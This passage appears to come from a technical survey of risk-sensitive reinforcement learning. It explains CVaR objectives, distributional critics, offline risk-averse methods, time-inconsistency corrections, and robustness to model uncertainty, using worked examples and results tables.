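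The result is closely related to the threshold formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. Since min(Z, C) = C − (C − Z)₊, maximising the mean capped return is the same as minimising the expected shortfall below the fixed threshold C. The running return is again useful to the agent, and Mead and colleagues include it in the state.

Capping makes better use of the data because it allows a different baseline. The capped objective is an ordinary mean over all episodes, so its gradient is E[(min(Z, C) − b) · S] for any constant b. If b and C equal q, every episode above the quantile has zero weight and the formula is α times the CVaR gradient. With a lower b, successful episodes have positive weights and reinforce the actions that led to them. Mead and colleagues train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm that uses a learned value function as its baseline.

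The right cap can also remove a local optimum. In the choice between the bold and safe actions at α = 0.2, the VaR of the best policy is 50. With C = 50, the bold action has a mean capped return of 35 and the safe one has 50, so the gradient points towards the safe action however often the agent currently takes it. If the cap is above about 67, the bold action has the higher mean capped return.

Since the correct cap is unknown, the algorithm estimates it. After each batch, it moves C part of the way towards the current policy's VaR, but never below a fixed minimum. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the highest attainable CVaR, which can't exceed the VaR of π*. Mead and colleagues recommend a value slightly above the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. In the guarded maze, an agent that never reaches the target gets a return of −32. With a cap of −30, a successful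 episode could still count for two points more than a failed one, so the gradient wouldn't vanish.

The proof covers only the correct cap, not one that moves during training. If the agent almost always takes the bold action at first, its VaR at α = 0.2 is 100. The cap then rises towards 100 and may pass 67 before the agent switches to the safe action.

Mead and colleagues tested the method on a betting game, a driving route and two guarded mazes, and report consistently better results than their baselines, which included a PPO version of the CVaR gradient. The betting game, with α = 0.2, shows how far expected return and CVaR can diverge. The agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80% chance of winning. Staking everything on each bet gives the highest mean, but it produces 1,024 tokens in 26% of games and nothing in the rest.

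*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead adds a term that raises the VaR of the return. VaR has a valid dynamic-programming recursion, so optimizing this term can use all the sampled data. The paper reports substantially better results than the plain CVaR gradient for policies that depend only on the current state. The CVaR gradient is still needed to account for the size of the losses below the VaR.

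## Critics that predict the return distribution and reweight its quantiles

A distributional critic is a value network that predicts the whole distribution of the return after an action. From that prediction, the agent can compute CVaR, or any other weighting of the quantiles, and choose the action with the best score. The critic can learn from every step, including steps recorded under earlier policies, whereas the CVaR policy gradient needs complete episodes and discards most of them.

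### Learning a distribution one step at a time

Let Z(s, a) be the return still to come when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. It satisfies the distributional Bellman equation,

Z(s, a) =ᴰ R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and =ᴰ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The right-hand side mixes the distributions of the possible next states and doesn't average them. If an action leads with equal probability to a state that always returns 0 or to one that always returns 100, the undiscounted return is 0 or 100 and never 50.

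Many distributional critics describe the distribution by its quantiles and learn these by quantile regression. For an estimate q of the τ-quantile, the loss on one observed return Z is

ρ_τ = τ(Z − q) if Z is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − Z) if Z is below q.

Raising q slightly lowers the loss at rate τ for each return above q and raises it at rate 1 − τ for each return below. The two effects balance when a fraction τ of the returns lie below q. The loss is also closely related to CVaR. Its average is τ times the gap between the mean return and the threshold expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev maximise, so the lowest possible average loss is

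τ · (E[Z] − CVaR_τ(Z)).

For the delivery robot's ten returns and τ = 0.2, this is 0.2 × (40 + 15) = 11.

To train the critic, the algorithm takes a recorded step (s, a, r, s′) and picks a next action a′. It multiplies each predicted quantile at (s′, a′) by γ, adds r, and treats the results as observed returns. With r = 1, γ = 0.9 and predicted quantiles of −20, 10 and 40, the targets are −17, 10 and 37. The update moves every quantile at (s, a) to reduce its combined loss on the three targets. Over many steps from the same state and action, the targets from each next state appear in proportion to how often that state occurs.

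Most implementations use the quantile Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors smaller than a threshold k. This smooths the gradient but shifts the estimates. If the return is 0 or 1 with equal probability and k = 1, the estimate of the 0.25-quantile settles at 0.25, although the true value is 0.

The early quantile network QR-DQN predicts a fixed set of quantiles. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) instead makes the quantile level τ an input to the network. The network turns τ into 64 features, multiplies them by its features of the state, and outputs the τ-quantile for every action, so the agent can compute any quantile it needs. The paper compares agents that maximise the mean return on 57 Atari games. Its agent reached a median score of 218% of human performance, while QR-DQN reached 193% and Rainbow, a distributional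 agent with several further improvements, reached 230%.

### Turning a distortion function into a decision

The mean return is the average of the quantiles over all levels from 0 to 1. To change the weighting, the agent draws τ uniformly from that range but uses the network to estimate the quantile at β(τ), where β is a distortion function. It scores each action by the average of these estimates and takes the action with the highest score. Dabney and colleagues used 32 draws per decision.

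For CVaR, β(τ) = ατ. The agent therefore draws levels uniformly from 0 to α and averages the predicted returns.

The Wang measure uses β(τ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and a negative η makes the agent cautious. The power measure uses β(τ) = 1 − (1 − τ)^(1/(1 + |η|)) for negative η. At η = −2, the power score is the expected lowest return among three independent episodes. The table applies each measure to the robot's ten returns. The last column shows the weight each measure would give to a 1-in-1,000 disaster that was the worst possible outcome.

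| Measure | Weight on −40 | Weight on 10 | Weight on the three 65s | Score | Weight on the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 40 | 0.1% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −6 | 0.4% |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 15.5 | 1.0% |
| Power, η = −2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 13.4 | 0.3% |

CVaR is the most cautious of the three measures on the ten returns, but the Wang measure is the most cautious on the rare disaster. CVaR multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 4 and the power measure by at most 3, while the Wang measure's factor grows without limit as the worst outcome becomes rarer. Unlike CVaR, the Wang and power measures also rise when the best returns improve. If the three returns of 65 rose to 650, the Wang score would rise to about 75 and the power score to about 29.

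Dabney and colleagues tried several distortions on six Atari games and scored the agents by mean return. Cautious agents did clearly better than the risk-neutral agent in Asterix and Assault, but CVaR at 0.1 scored somewhat lower in Qbert and Space Invaders. Caution may help because it keeps the player alive longer, which earns more points in many games. Since the scores are means, we can't tell from them whether the cautious agents did better in their worst episodes.

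### An actor-critic for continuous actions

A robot that sets joint torques can't score every possible action. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the actor, to produce actions that the critic scores highly. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *DSAC*, combined a quantile critic with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages exploration by adding a bonus for unpredictable actions. One round of training has four steps:

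1. The agent acts in the environment and adds each step (s, a, r, s′) to a memory.
2. For a batch of steps from this memory, the actor draws a next action a′ at s′. Two critics predict the quantiles of the return that follows. At each level, the algorithm takes the lower prediction, multiplies it by γ and adds r to get the target. It also adds the exploration bonus.
3. Each critic adjusts its quantiles at (s, a) to reduce the quantile Huber loss on these targets. The predictions in step 2 come from slowly updated copies of the critics, so the targets don't shift too quickly.
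4. The actor draws a new action at s, and the critics predict its quantiles. The distortion function weights them to give a score. The algorithm follows the gradient of this score through the critic to the action, and from the action to the actor's weights, and changes the weights to raise the score plus the bonus.

The risk-sensitive version predicts the exploration bonus separately and applies the distortion only to the reward, because random variation in the bonus isn't a risk the designer cares about.

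Taking the lower prediction at each level protects against overestimation but can cause underestimation. If one critic predicts quantiles of 0 and 10 and the other predicts 4 and 6, both have a mean of 5, but the lower predictions are 0 and 6, with a mean of 3. Ma and colleagues argue that the lower estimates are more accurate. They found that DSAC's two critics disagreed less than SAC's, but two critics can agree and both be wrong.

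The 2025 journal version of the paper compares risk-neutral DSAC with five baselines on six simulated walking tasks. DSAC had the highest mean return in four, tied for first in one and came second in the other. On the humanoid, the hardest body to control, it scored 8,673, compared with 6,547 for SAC and 7,256 for a method with the same kind of critic but no exploration bonus.

These simulators are deterministic, so Ma and colleagues added randomness to test the risk-sensitive version. In one task, a point has to reach a goal without entering a danger zone. Inside the zone, it incurs a penalty of 10 with a probability that rises to 0.1 at the centre. In the other task, a four-legged robot called Ant does the same in a larger area, with a penalty of 200. They trained five policies for each objective and tested each policy in 100 episodes.

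| Training objective | Point: mean | Point: CVaR at 0.1 | Ant: mean | Ant: CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −7.20 | −13.6 | −442 | −813 |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | −7.13 | −11.0 | −427 | −776 |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −7.35 | −10.8 | −920 | −1,623 |
| Wang, η = −0.75 | −7.12 | −11.3 | −384 | −651 |

For the point, training on CVaR at 0.1 gave the best result on that measure and barely lowered mean return. For Ant, the same objective gave by far the worst result, even on CVaR at 0.1 itself. Ma and colleagues explain that the robot had to learn to walk and navigate at once, and that CVaR at 0.1 gives better outcomes so little weight that the robot doesn't explore enough. The Wang measure, which gives every quantile some weight, had the best mean and tail. CVaR at 0.25 beat the mean objective only slightly, by less than the variation between training runs.

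Each of these policies has a fixed degree of caution. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) points out that DSAC can learn only one type of risk-sensitive policy at a time.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded steps and can't try new actions. The critic may predict high returns for actions missing from the data, and the actor will then choose them. The problem is worse when the critic estimates the lower tail of the return distribution, because the data may contain no example of the accident that an untried action would cause.

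*Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Urpí et al., 2021) presents O-RAAC, which restricts the actor to reduce this problem. It extends BCQ, an earlier offline algorithm in which a generative model learns to imitate the actions in the data and a second network makes small changes to its suggestions. O-RAAC's distributional critic scores the changed actions by CVaR or another risk measure.

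They tested O-RAAC on simulated robots whose recorded data included rare penalties for entering a risky region. O-RAAC had a higher CVaR at 0.1 than the baselines in every environment. Two offline methods that maximise the mean, BEAR and O-D4PG, usually had good mean returns, especially on medium-quality data, but poor tail returns. O-RAAC needed both its imitation model and its risk-averse learner, since the imitation model alone copied the recorded policy's poor risk performance and the same learner without the imitation model did poorly on every measure.

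*Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) describes several later alternatives. CODAC adds a distributional critic to CQL, an offline method that lowers the critic's value estimates for untried actions. Another method changes the network so that its quantiles stay in order. A third learns a model of the environment and optimises a nested risk measure, but errors in the model can accumulate over many steps.

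### What the learner optimises when it applies CVaR afresh

The decision rule of Dabney and colleagues compares actions by the CVaR of the remaining return, using the same α in every state. Because CVaR is time-inconsistent, it wasn't clear which objective this rule maximises over a whole episode. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, proved that the rule in general maximises neither static nor nested CVaR.

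Their proof uses two small tasks. In a version of the first with α = 0.4, the agent can take a certain 10 or gamble on up to two fair coin tosses. Heads on the first toss pays 100. After tails, the agent tosses again, for 100 on heads or 0 on tails. The gamble therefore returns 0 with probability 0.25 and 100 otherwise, so its static CVaR is (0.25 × 0 + 0.15 × 100)/0.4 = 37.5. Its nested CVaR is 0, because the second toss alone has a CVaR of 0 and the first toss leads to it with probability 0.5, which exceeds α. An agent maximizing nested CVaR would take the certain 10, but the distributional learner predicts the gamble's true return distribution and takes the gamble.

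In the second task, the agent has to toss the first coin, but after tails it can take a guaranteed 10 instead of tossing the second. At that point, the second coin has a CVaR of 0, so the learner takes the 10. Its episodes return 10 or 100 with equal probability, so their CVaR is 10. Tossing the second coin would have raised it to 37.5.

In the second task, the critic predicted the correct distribution for each policy, but the learner erred because it treated the decision after tails as the start of a new episode. The rule thus evaluates a plan by its true distribution, as static CVaR does, but makes later choices as nested CVaR would.

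Repeated small risks can have a similar effect. In another of Lim and Malik's tasks, the agent chooses three times in a row, with a discount factor of 0.9, between a risky reward with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 and a safer one with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. At α = 0.7, always taking the risky reward gives a CVaR of about 1.93, because good and bad rewards partly cancel over three steps. But when only one choice remains, the safer reward has the higher CVaR. A learner that applies the rule perfectly takes the safer reward every time and gets a CVaR of about 1.86.

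The actors in risk-sensitive DSAC and O-RAAC also maximise the distorted value of the return remaining from each state, so the objection applies to them. Their test scores can still have better tails, but a policy trained at α = 0.1 isn't necessarily the best for the worst tenth of episodes.

### Correcting the rule with a running threshold

In Lim and Malik's correction, the agent tracks b, the amount it still needs to reach a threshold, as in Bäuerle and Ott's method. At the start of an episode, it takes the action with the highest CVaR and sets b to that action's VaR. After that, it chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall E[(b − Z)₊], which it can compute from the predicted quantiles. During training, the replay memory also stores b, and the algorithm uses the same rule to pick the next action for each target.

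In the second coin task, the best policy has a VaR of 100. After tails, b is still 100. The expected shortfall is 50 for the second coin and 90 for the certain payment, so the agent correctly tosses the coin.

However, this works only if the threshold b is right. Suppose the critic has learned the return distribution of the policy that takes the certain 10. That policy's VaR is 10, so b is 10. The certain payment then never falls short of b, while the coin falls short by 5 on average. The agent therefore keeps taking the certain payment, which has a CVaR of 10, although the coin has a CVaR of 37.5. The update rule doesn't correct this, even though the critic predicts the policy's returns accurately.

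Lim and Malik prove that the new update leaves an optimal policy unchanged if that policy is unique and depends only on the current state, and if the thresholds suit it. They leave open whether training converges to that policy from an arbitrary starting point. The critic also stores only one distribution for each state and action, although the best later actions, and therefore the true distribution, may depend on b.

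They tested the corrected method on deciding when to exercise stock options, first in a price simulator fitted to data on ten large US companies from 2005 to 2015, then on real prices from 2016 to 2019. In both tests, it had a higher CVaR than the original rule across the levels tested, especially at low α. The test on real prices used only ten episodes per policy, so each policy's worst tenth was a single episode. In the Atari game Asterix, with α = 0.25 and three training runs, the corrected method also had a better tail overall than the original rule, which did worse than a risk-neutral agent in both mean and CVaR. Those agents trained for 30 million steps, and longer training might change how they rank.

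Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extend the threshold approach to static spectral risk measures. These are weighted averages of the quantiles in which a better quantile never has more weight than a worse one. Every such measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels, and each CVaR has its own threshold w. Once the thresholds are fixed, the objective is the mean of a transformed return. For example, if the measure gives equal weight to the mean and to CVaR at 0.1, it equals

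0.5 · E[Z] + 0.5 · max over w of { w − 10 · E[(w − Z)₊] }.

With w fixed, losing one point of return lowers the objective by 0.5 when the return is above w and by 5.5 when it is below. Ordinary reinforcement learning can maximise this objective if the agent's state includes the running return. The algorithm then resets each threshold to the matching quantile of the new policy's return and repeats the two steps. The distributional critic predicts these quantiles at the starting state.

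If the agent solves each problem exactly, no round can lower the objective. But the procedure can stop too early, as the coin task shows for CVaR at 0.4. With the threshold w at 10, the certain payment scores 10 and the second coin scores 3.75, so the agent takes the payment and the threshold doesn't change. At w = 100, the scores are −12.5 and 37.5, so the agent would choose the second coin. Trying several starting thresholds would find the better policy in this task.

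*On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) also targets static CVaR, but with policy gradients. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) notes that most existing methods search only among policies that depend on the current state, which isn't enough for static CVaR.

### Convergence and errors in the tail

For a fixed policy, repeated Bellman updates make the predicted return distribution converge to the true one. Researchers measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the average gap between matching quantiles of the two distributions. Each exact update multiplies the largest such distance over all states and actions by at most the discount factor γ. Dabney and co-authors proved a similar result for updates that keep only a fixed set of quantiles.

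The guarantee weakens when the agent also improves its policy. Suppose one action always returns 50 and another returns 0 or 100 with equal probability. A tiny change in the estimated means can switch the agent from one to the other and change the whole predicted distribution. The means still converge, because each target's mean depends only on the means at the next state. This argument doesn't extend to CVaR, because the CVaR of a mixture depends on the full distributions being mixed. Ma and colleagues prove that with SAC's exploration bonus, the whole distribution converges to a unique limit, because a small change in the means changes the action probabilities only slightly. Their theorem covers the policy that maximises the mean plus the bonus, but not the risk-sensitive version.

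Even a converged critic can miss rare events. In a network with 32 evenly spaced quantiles, the lowest level is 1/64, or about 0.016. If the robot has a 1% chance of crashing on its last step, all 32 quantiles correspond to a safe trip. One step earlier, the target combines another 1% chance of a crash with a prediction that includes no crashes, so the crash again falls below the lowest level. With the plain quantile loss, this repeats at every step. Over 100 steps, the true probability of a crash is 63%, but the critic predicts none, and its estimate of the mean is wrong too. An implicit quantile network can represent lower levels because it accepts any τ.

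The critic still has to learn the low quantiles from few examples. For normally distributed returns, estimating the 0.01-quantile as precisely as the median takes about nine times as many independent episodes. The predicted quantiles can also come out in the wrong order, with the 0.05-quantile above the 0.1-quantile. *Quantile Q-Learning* (2025) describes networks that enforce the correct order. It also describes a 2025 network that learns both quantiles and expectiles, a smooth relative of quantiles. That network provably converges to the true distribution as the number of estimated levels goes to infinity, but a real network estimates only finitely many.

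### Benchmarks and uses in 2025 and 2026

Several recent evaluations use a risk-sensitive version of D4RL, a collection of recorded data for offline learning. This version adds rare, severe penalties to simulated robot tasks of up to 500 steps. *RS-Diffuser* (2026) uses a distributional critic to guide a planner that generates whole trajectories. It reports the best overall results and beats other methods in most settings. UDAC, an earlier risk-sensitive method, also did relatively well, while CQL, which maximises the mean, did poorly. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same benchmark to test a method that infers an expert's rewards from ten demonstrations. The expert was a CVaR version of DSAC. The new method did better than ValueDICE, which assumes the expert maximises the mean, and copying the expert's actions worked moderately well.

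*Value Flows* (2025) uses a much smaller test, a machine-replacement task with 11 states, and measures CVaR at 0.1. The policy with the highest mean never replaces the machine and accepts a highly variable reward at the end. Ordinary Q-learning found that policy immediately and never learned a cautious one, as expected, because it stores only means.

Engineers still use the original approach. *Every minute counts* (2026) controls a wind farm's power output with a quantile critic and an actor that maximises CVaR. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plans spacecraft inspections with a fixed-quantile network and computes a risk-adjusted score for each action from the network's predictions. Lim and Malik's objection applies to both designs if they ignore the return the agent has already earned.

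## Risk about chance and risk about the model

CVaR averages the return over the worst fraction of episodes, so the risk it measures depends on what varies between episodes. If episodes differ only by chance events in one simulator, the worst fraction consists of unlucky runs. If the designer also varies the simulator between episodes, the worst fraction includes runs in unfavourable simulators, and optimizing the same formula then also protects against some errors in the model.

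### Four scores for the same action

Suppose engineers think a new warehouse floor grips well with probability 0.8 (model 1) and is slippery with probability 0.2 (model 2). A robot on the fast route earns 100 with probability 0.9 in model 1 and 0.3 in model 2, and otherwise earns 0. On the slow route, it always earns 60 in model 1 and 20 in model 2. The table shows the scores for both routes at α = 0.2.

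| Objective | Fast route | Slow route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 78 | 52 | fast |
| Average of the CVaRs within each model | 40 | 52 | slow |
| CVaR of the two model means | 30 | 20 | fast |
| CVaR of all outcomes | 0 | 20 | slow |

The fast route's mean is 90 in model 1 and 30 in model 2, which gives 78 overall. In model 1, half of the worst fifth of trips fail, so CVaR is 50. In model 2, 70% of trips fail, so CVaR is 0. The weighted average of the two CVaRs is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40. The CVaR of the model means is 30 because model 2 makes up all of the worst fifth. The overall probability of failure is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22, so the worst fifth of all outcomes contains only zeros and its CVaR is 0.

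Averaging the CVaRs within each model penalises the fast route for its unpredictable trips but ignores the risk that the engineers have the worse floor. Taking the CVaR of the model means accounts for that risk but ignores the variation between trips. The CVaR of all outcomes accounts for both risks, because its adversary can spend a single budget on the choice of floor and the outcome of each trip. With a budget of 5, the adversary can raise the probability of the slippery floor from 0.2 to 0.64 and make every trip fail on either floor. This is within the budget because no failing outcome becomes more than 4.6 times as likely as before.

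Rigter notes that luck averages out over many runs in the same environment, so the right choice depends partly on how often the robot will run. If an episode consists of ten trips on the same floor, the CVaR of all outcomes for the fast route is already about 29.8 per trip, close to the 30 in the third row. The fourth row is more relevant for a single trip with a fragile load.

### Training on the worst simulators

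Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, put this idea into practice for simulated robots whose masses and joints might differ from those of the real machine. Before training, the designer specifies a probability distribution over the uncertain physical parameters. Each policy update then has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters from the distribution.
2. Run the current policy for one episode with each set.
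3. Keep the fraction α of episodes with the lowest returns.
4. Update the policy on these episodes alone, using trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy.

The paper's objective is the CVaR of the model means, but its algorithm ranks single episodes. It therefore comes closer to optimizing the CVaR of all outcomes, which for the fast route is 0 instead of 30. To target the model means, the designer would have to run several episodes with each set of parameters and average their returns before ranking. The difference was probably small in the paper's experiments, because for the trained policy at α = 0.1, the 10th percentile of the return on a given robot body was almost the same as the mean, so chance had little effect.

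The baseline introduces another approximation. The exact CVaR gradient compares each return with the α-quantile, but Rajeswaran and colleagues use a value function fitted to the retained episodes, which estimates something closer to their average return. An episode that is bad overall but better than the others in the tail can then get a positive weight. The baseline still helped a lot, and performance dropped quickly without it.

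Rajeswaran and colleagues ran their main test on a one-legged hopper with uncertain torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The mass, for example, had a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5, within limits of 3 and 9. Training started with 100 updates at α = 1, because a low α from the start made learning unstable, and continued with 100 updates at the final α. They then tested each policy on a grid of parameter values.

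| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Varied simulators, α = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Varied simulators, α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| Varied simulators, α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Varied simulators, α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Varied simulators, α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

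Most of the improvement in the mean came from varying the simulators, without any risk aversion. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 then more than doubled the 10th percentile and reduced the mean by 5%. Lowering α further to 0.05 reduced both. Each update then used only about 12 episodes, so noisier learning may explain part of this decline.

### An agent that can learn which model is right

EPOpt's policies have to work when the robot's parameters are unknown, but an agent can often learn about its environment as it acts. On the warehouse floor, one successful trip on the fast route raises the probability of good grip from 0.8 to 0.92, and one failure lowers it to 0.36. If the robot has more trips to make, it can use the updated probability to choose the next route.

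A Bayes-adaptive MDP builds such learning into the planning problem. Its state includes the physical state and the history of the episode, and the agent uses the history to update its probabilities for the candidate models. Rigter and colleagues maximise the CVaR of the total return in this problem, so the agent weighs the risk of a test against the value of what it may reveal.

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode, so their algorithm, RA-BAMCP, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a tree of possible futures and concentrates on promising branches. At each simulated step, the agent picks an action, and an adversary changes the probabilities of the next states within its remaining budget. The algorithm then draws the next state from the changed probabilities and updates the probability of each model. The adversary has infinitely many options,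 so the search begins with a few and gradually adds others that a statistical model predicts will lower the return. The agent searches again after every real step. The search uses the running risk level, so the flaw that Hau and colleagues found in that recursion applies here too, but the results below come from running the policies.

In a betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and has six chances to bet. It doesn't know the probability of winning, which has a prior mean of 10/11. Most of the prior's weight is near 0 and 1, so the game is usually either very good or very bad. One comparison method planned for CVaR in a single averaged model, with a 10/11 chance of winning each bet. In that model, the chance of six straight losses is about 1 in 1.8 million. Under the prior, it is 1.9%, because an agent that has lost once is probably playing a bad game.

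| Planning method | CVaR at 0.03 | CVaR at 0.2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.03 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Averaged model, α = 0.03 | 0 | 10.5 | 15.7 |
| RA-BAMCP, α = 0.2 | 0 | 20.1 | 46.8 |
| Averaged model, α = 0.2 | 0 | 19.3 | 39.9 |
| Bayes-adaptive planning for the mean | 0 | 17.1 | 59.4 |

At α = 0.03, RA-BAMCP ended with almost exactly the money it started with, while planning in the averaged model led to ruin in the worst 3% of games. At α = 0.2, the difference between the two methods' CVaRs was smaller than the standard error of about 1.

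Rigter and colleagues also tested a car that had to cross a network of four types of road with unknown travel times. The car could discover that one type was slow and avoid it for the rest of the trip. At α = 0.2, RA-BAMCP reached a CVaR of 27.8, compared with 20.4 for the averaged model and 21.5 for planning that maximised the mean. This caution lowered the mean from 50.2 to 38.3. In both tasks, they drew the 2,000 test environments from the same prior that the planner used, so the results show how well the method works when the prior is correct, but not when it is wrong.

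### One risk measure for both sources

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses risk aversion in offline learning to keep the policy away from actions that the data don't cover. Its method, 1R2R, trains an ensemble of neural networks on the recorded steps. Each network predicts a normal distribution over next states and rewards, and 1R2R treats all the networks as equally likely to be right.

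To create training data, 1R2R starts from a recorded state and lets the policy choose an action. It draws several next states from the ensemble and uses the critic to estimate their values. It then applies CVaR's adversary to this sample, drawing one of the low-value states at random. With ten samples and α = 0.2, it draws from the worst two. After a few steps, it starts again from another recorded state. Soft actor-critic then trains the policy on a mixture of these synthetic steps and the original data.

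The reason this covers both sources of uncertainty is easiest to see with normal distributions. Let σ_A be the standard deviation that each network predicts, and σ_E the standard deviation of the networks' mean predictions. If the value of the next state changes by K for each unit of change in the state, its standard deviation is

|K| · √(σ_A² + σ_E²),

and CVaR at 0.2 is 1.4 times this amount below the mean. With K = 1, σ_A = 3 and σ_E = 4, the penalty is 1.4 × 5 = 7. An action with σ_A = 5 and no disagreement between the networks gets the same penalty. The agent therefore avoids unfamiliar actions and gambles alike, but the score doesn't show which of the two it is avoiding.

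Unlike the CVaR of a whole episode, the method draws from the full ensemble at every step, as if the robot moved to a new floor before each trip, and it also applies the risk measure at every step. The table shows how each difference affects the fast route over ten trips at α = 0.2.

| Floor | Risk measure | Score per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all ten trips | once, for the episode | 30 |
| Drawn again for each trip | once, for the episode | 59 |
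| Drawn again for each trip | at every trip | 0 |

Repeatedly redrawing the floor makes the risk look too small because bad floors average out, whereas the real robot will have the same floor throughout. Applying CVaR at every trip makes the risk look too large, and the two errors may not cancel. Rigter and colleagues chose the risk setting and the length of the synthetic episodes by testing policies in the real environment, which a designer with only a fixed dataset couldn't do.

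The first tests of the method used simulated robots with deterministic physics, where disagreement in the ensemble is the main source of risk. Without risk-averse sampling, training often diverged or gave worse results. On one hopper dataset, a version with the Wang measure had a normalised mean return of 93, compared with 55 without risk aversion. On the matching datasets for two other robots, risk aversion made little difference.

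In a task with a random exchange rate, the agent had to convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline. With CVaR, 1R2R averaged 64 in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 31 without risk-averse sampling, but its overall mean fell from 100 to 79. A version with one network instead of an ensemble scored 61 in the tail, so most of the benefit in this task came from caution about the exchange rate's randomness. The offline method CODAC scored slightly higher than 1R2R in the tail, at 68.

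On a simulated HIV treatment task, 1R2R had a tail score of 54 and CODAC had 27. But RAMBO, which trains against an adversarial model and maximises the mean return, scored 53. On randomly disturbed robots, 1R2R did best when the data came from mediocre policies or was recorded while training one. Several risk-neutral methods did better than 1R2R when the data came from a mixture of mediocre and expert policies. On a walking robot with strong disturbances, 1R2R had a tail score of 11, while TD3+BC, which keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, scored 60.

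### Separate risk measures for chance and the model

*Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Queeney and Benosman, 2023) applies the risk measure across transition models. In the basic form, the agent averages the value of the next state within each sampled model and then applies a measure such as CVaR to those averages. For one trip on the fast route, this gives the 30 in the third row of the first table. By the dual form of CVaR, the method is robust to a limited reweighting of the models. Sorting the sampled averages is enough to find the worst reweighting, so there is no need to train a second learner.

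The number of sampled models affects the result. With five samples and α = 0.2, the score is the lowest of the five averages. There is a 33% chance that none of the five is the slippery floor, in which case the score is 90. The average estimate is therefore about 50 instead of the correct 30. An agent needs more samples to be cautious about unlikely models.

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use one risk measure for chance and another for the model. In terms of returns, their Bellman equation is

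V(s) = max over a of ρ_out over P of { ρ_in over s′ ~ P(· | s, a) of [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ] },

where P varies according to the agent's current beliefs about the transition probabilities. The inner measure ρ_in deals with luck within a model, and the outer measure ρ_out deals with uncertainty about which model is right. If both are means, the equation describes ordinary Bayesian reinforcement learning.

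Han and colleagues argue that separate measures are easier to interpret. Their example is a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. Applying CVaR at 0.05 to all uncertainty at once gives the average over the worst 5% of combined outcomes, which may come mostly from a few pessimistic distributions. Using separate measures, with an inner level of 0.05 and an outer level of 0.5, gives the average income of the poorest 5%, averaged over the less favourable half of the distributions.

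For the fast route, an inner level of 0.2 and an outer level of 0.5 give a score of (0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 50)/0.5 = 30. The two adversaries together can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 5 × 2 = 10, so the score can't be lower than the CVaR of all outcomes at level 0.1, which is 0 here. The separate scores are higher because the outer adversary can only double the probability of the slippery floor and can't use any of the inner adversary's budget.

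Their algorithm alternates between collecting data, updating its beliefs about the transition probabilities and recomputing the policy. For each value update, it samples models from the current beliefs, computes the inner measure in each one and applies the outer measure across the samples. They prove that the values converge to within a chosen tolerance of the optimal values for the training environment. The proof assumes that the prior gives positive density to every possible transition model and that the policy keeps trying every action.

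Convergence also means that the outer measure eventually has no effect, because the sampled models become nearly identical as the beliefs concentrate on the training environment. The outer measure then no longer protects the policy if the real environment differs from the training one. Han and colleagues suggest stopping data collection early to preserve some of this robustness, but the amount of data left uncollected has no particular relation to how much the two environments differ.

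In an inventory task, caution about luck and caution about the model led to different restocking policies. A risk-neutral agent restocked to 8 units once it had 2 or fewer. With CVaR at 0.2 as the inner measure, the agent restocked once it had 5 or fewer, but still to 8 units. A robust method that guarded against changes in the demand distribution restocked to 7.

Another experiment involved betting on whether the next total of ten coin tosses would be higher or lower, with a 60% chance of heads in training and other probabilities in testing. Using CVaR instead of the mean as the outer measure improved the result in the worst test environment. Both versions were also tested on real prices by hedging one option on each of two Chinese stock indices for a year. The CVaR version lost 401 yuan on one option and 190 on the other, while the mean version lost 96 and 99. A standard hedging rule lost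 more than either, at 455 and 253. This is weak evidence about the value of the outer measure because there was only one price history for each option.

### What distributional critics and ensembles measure

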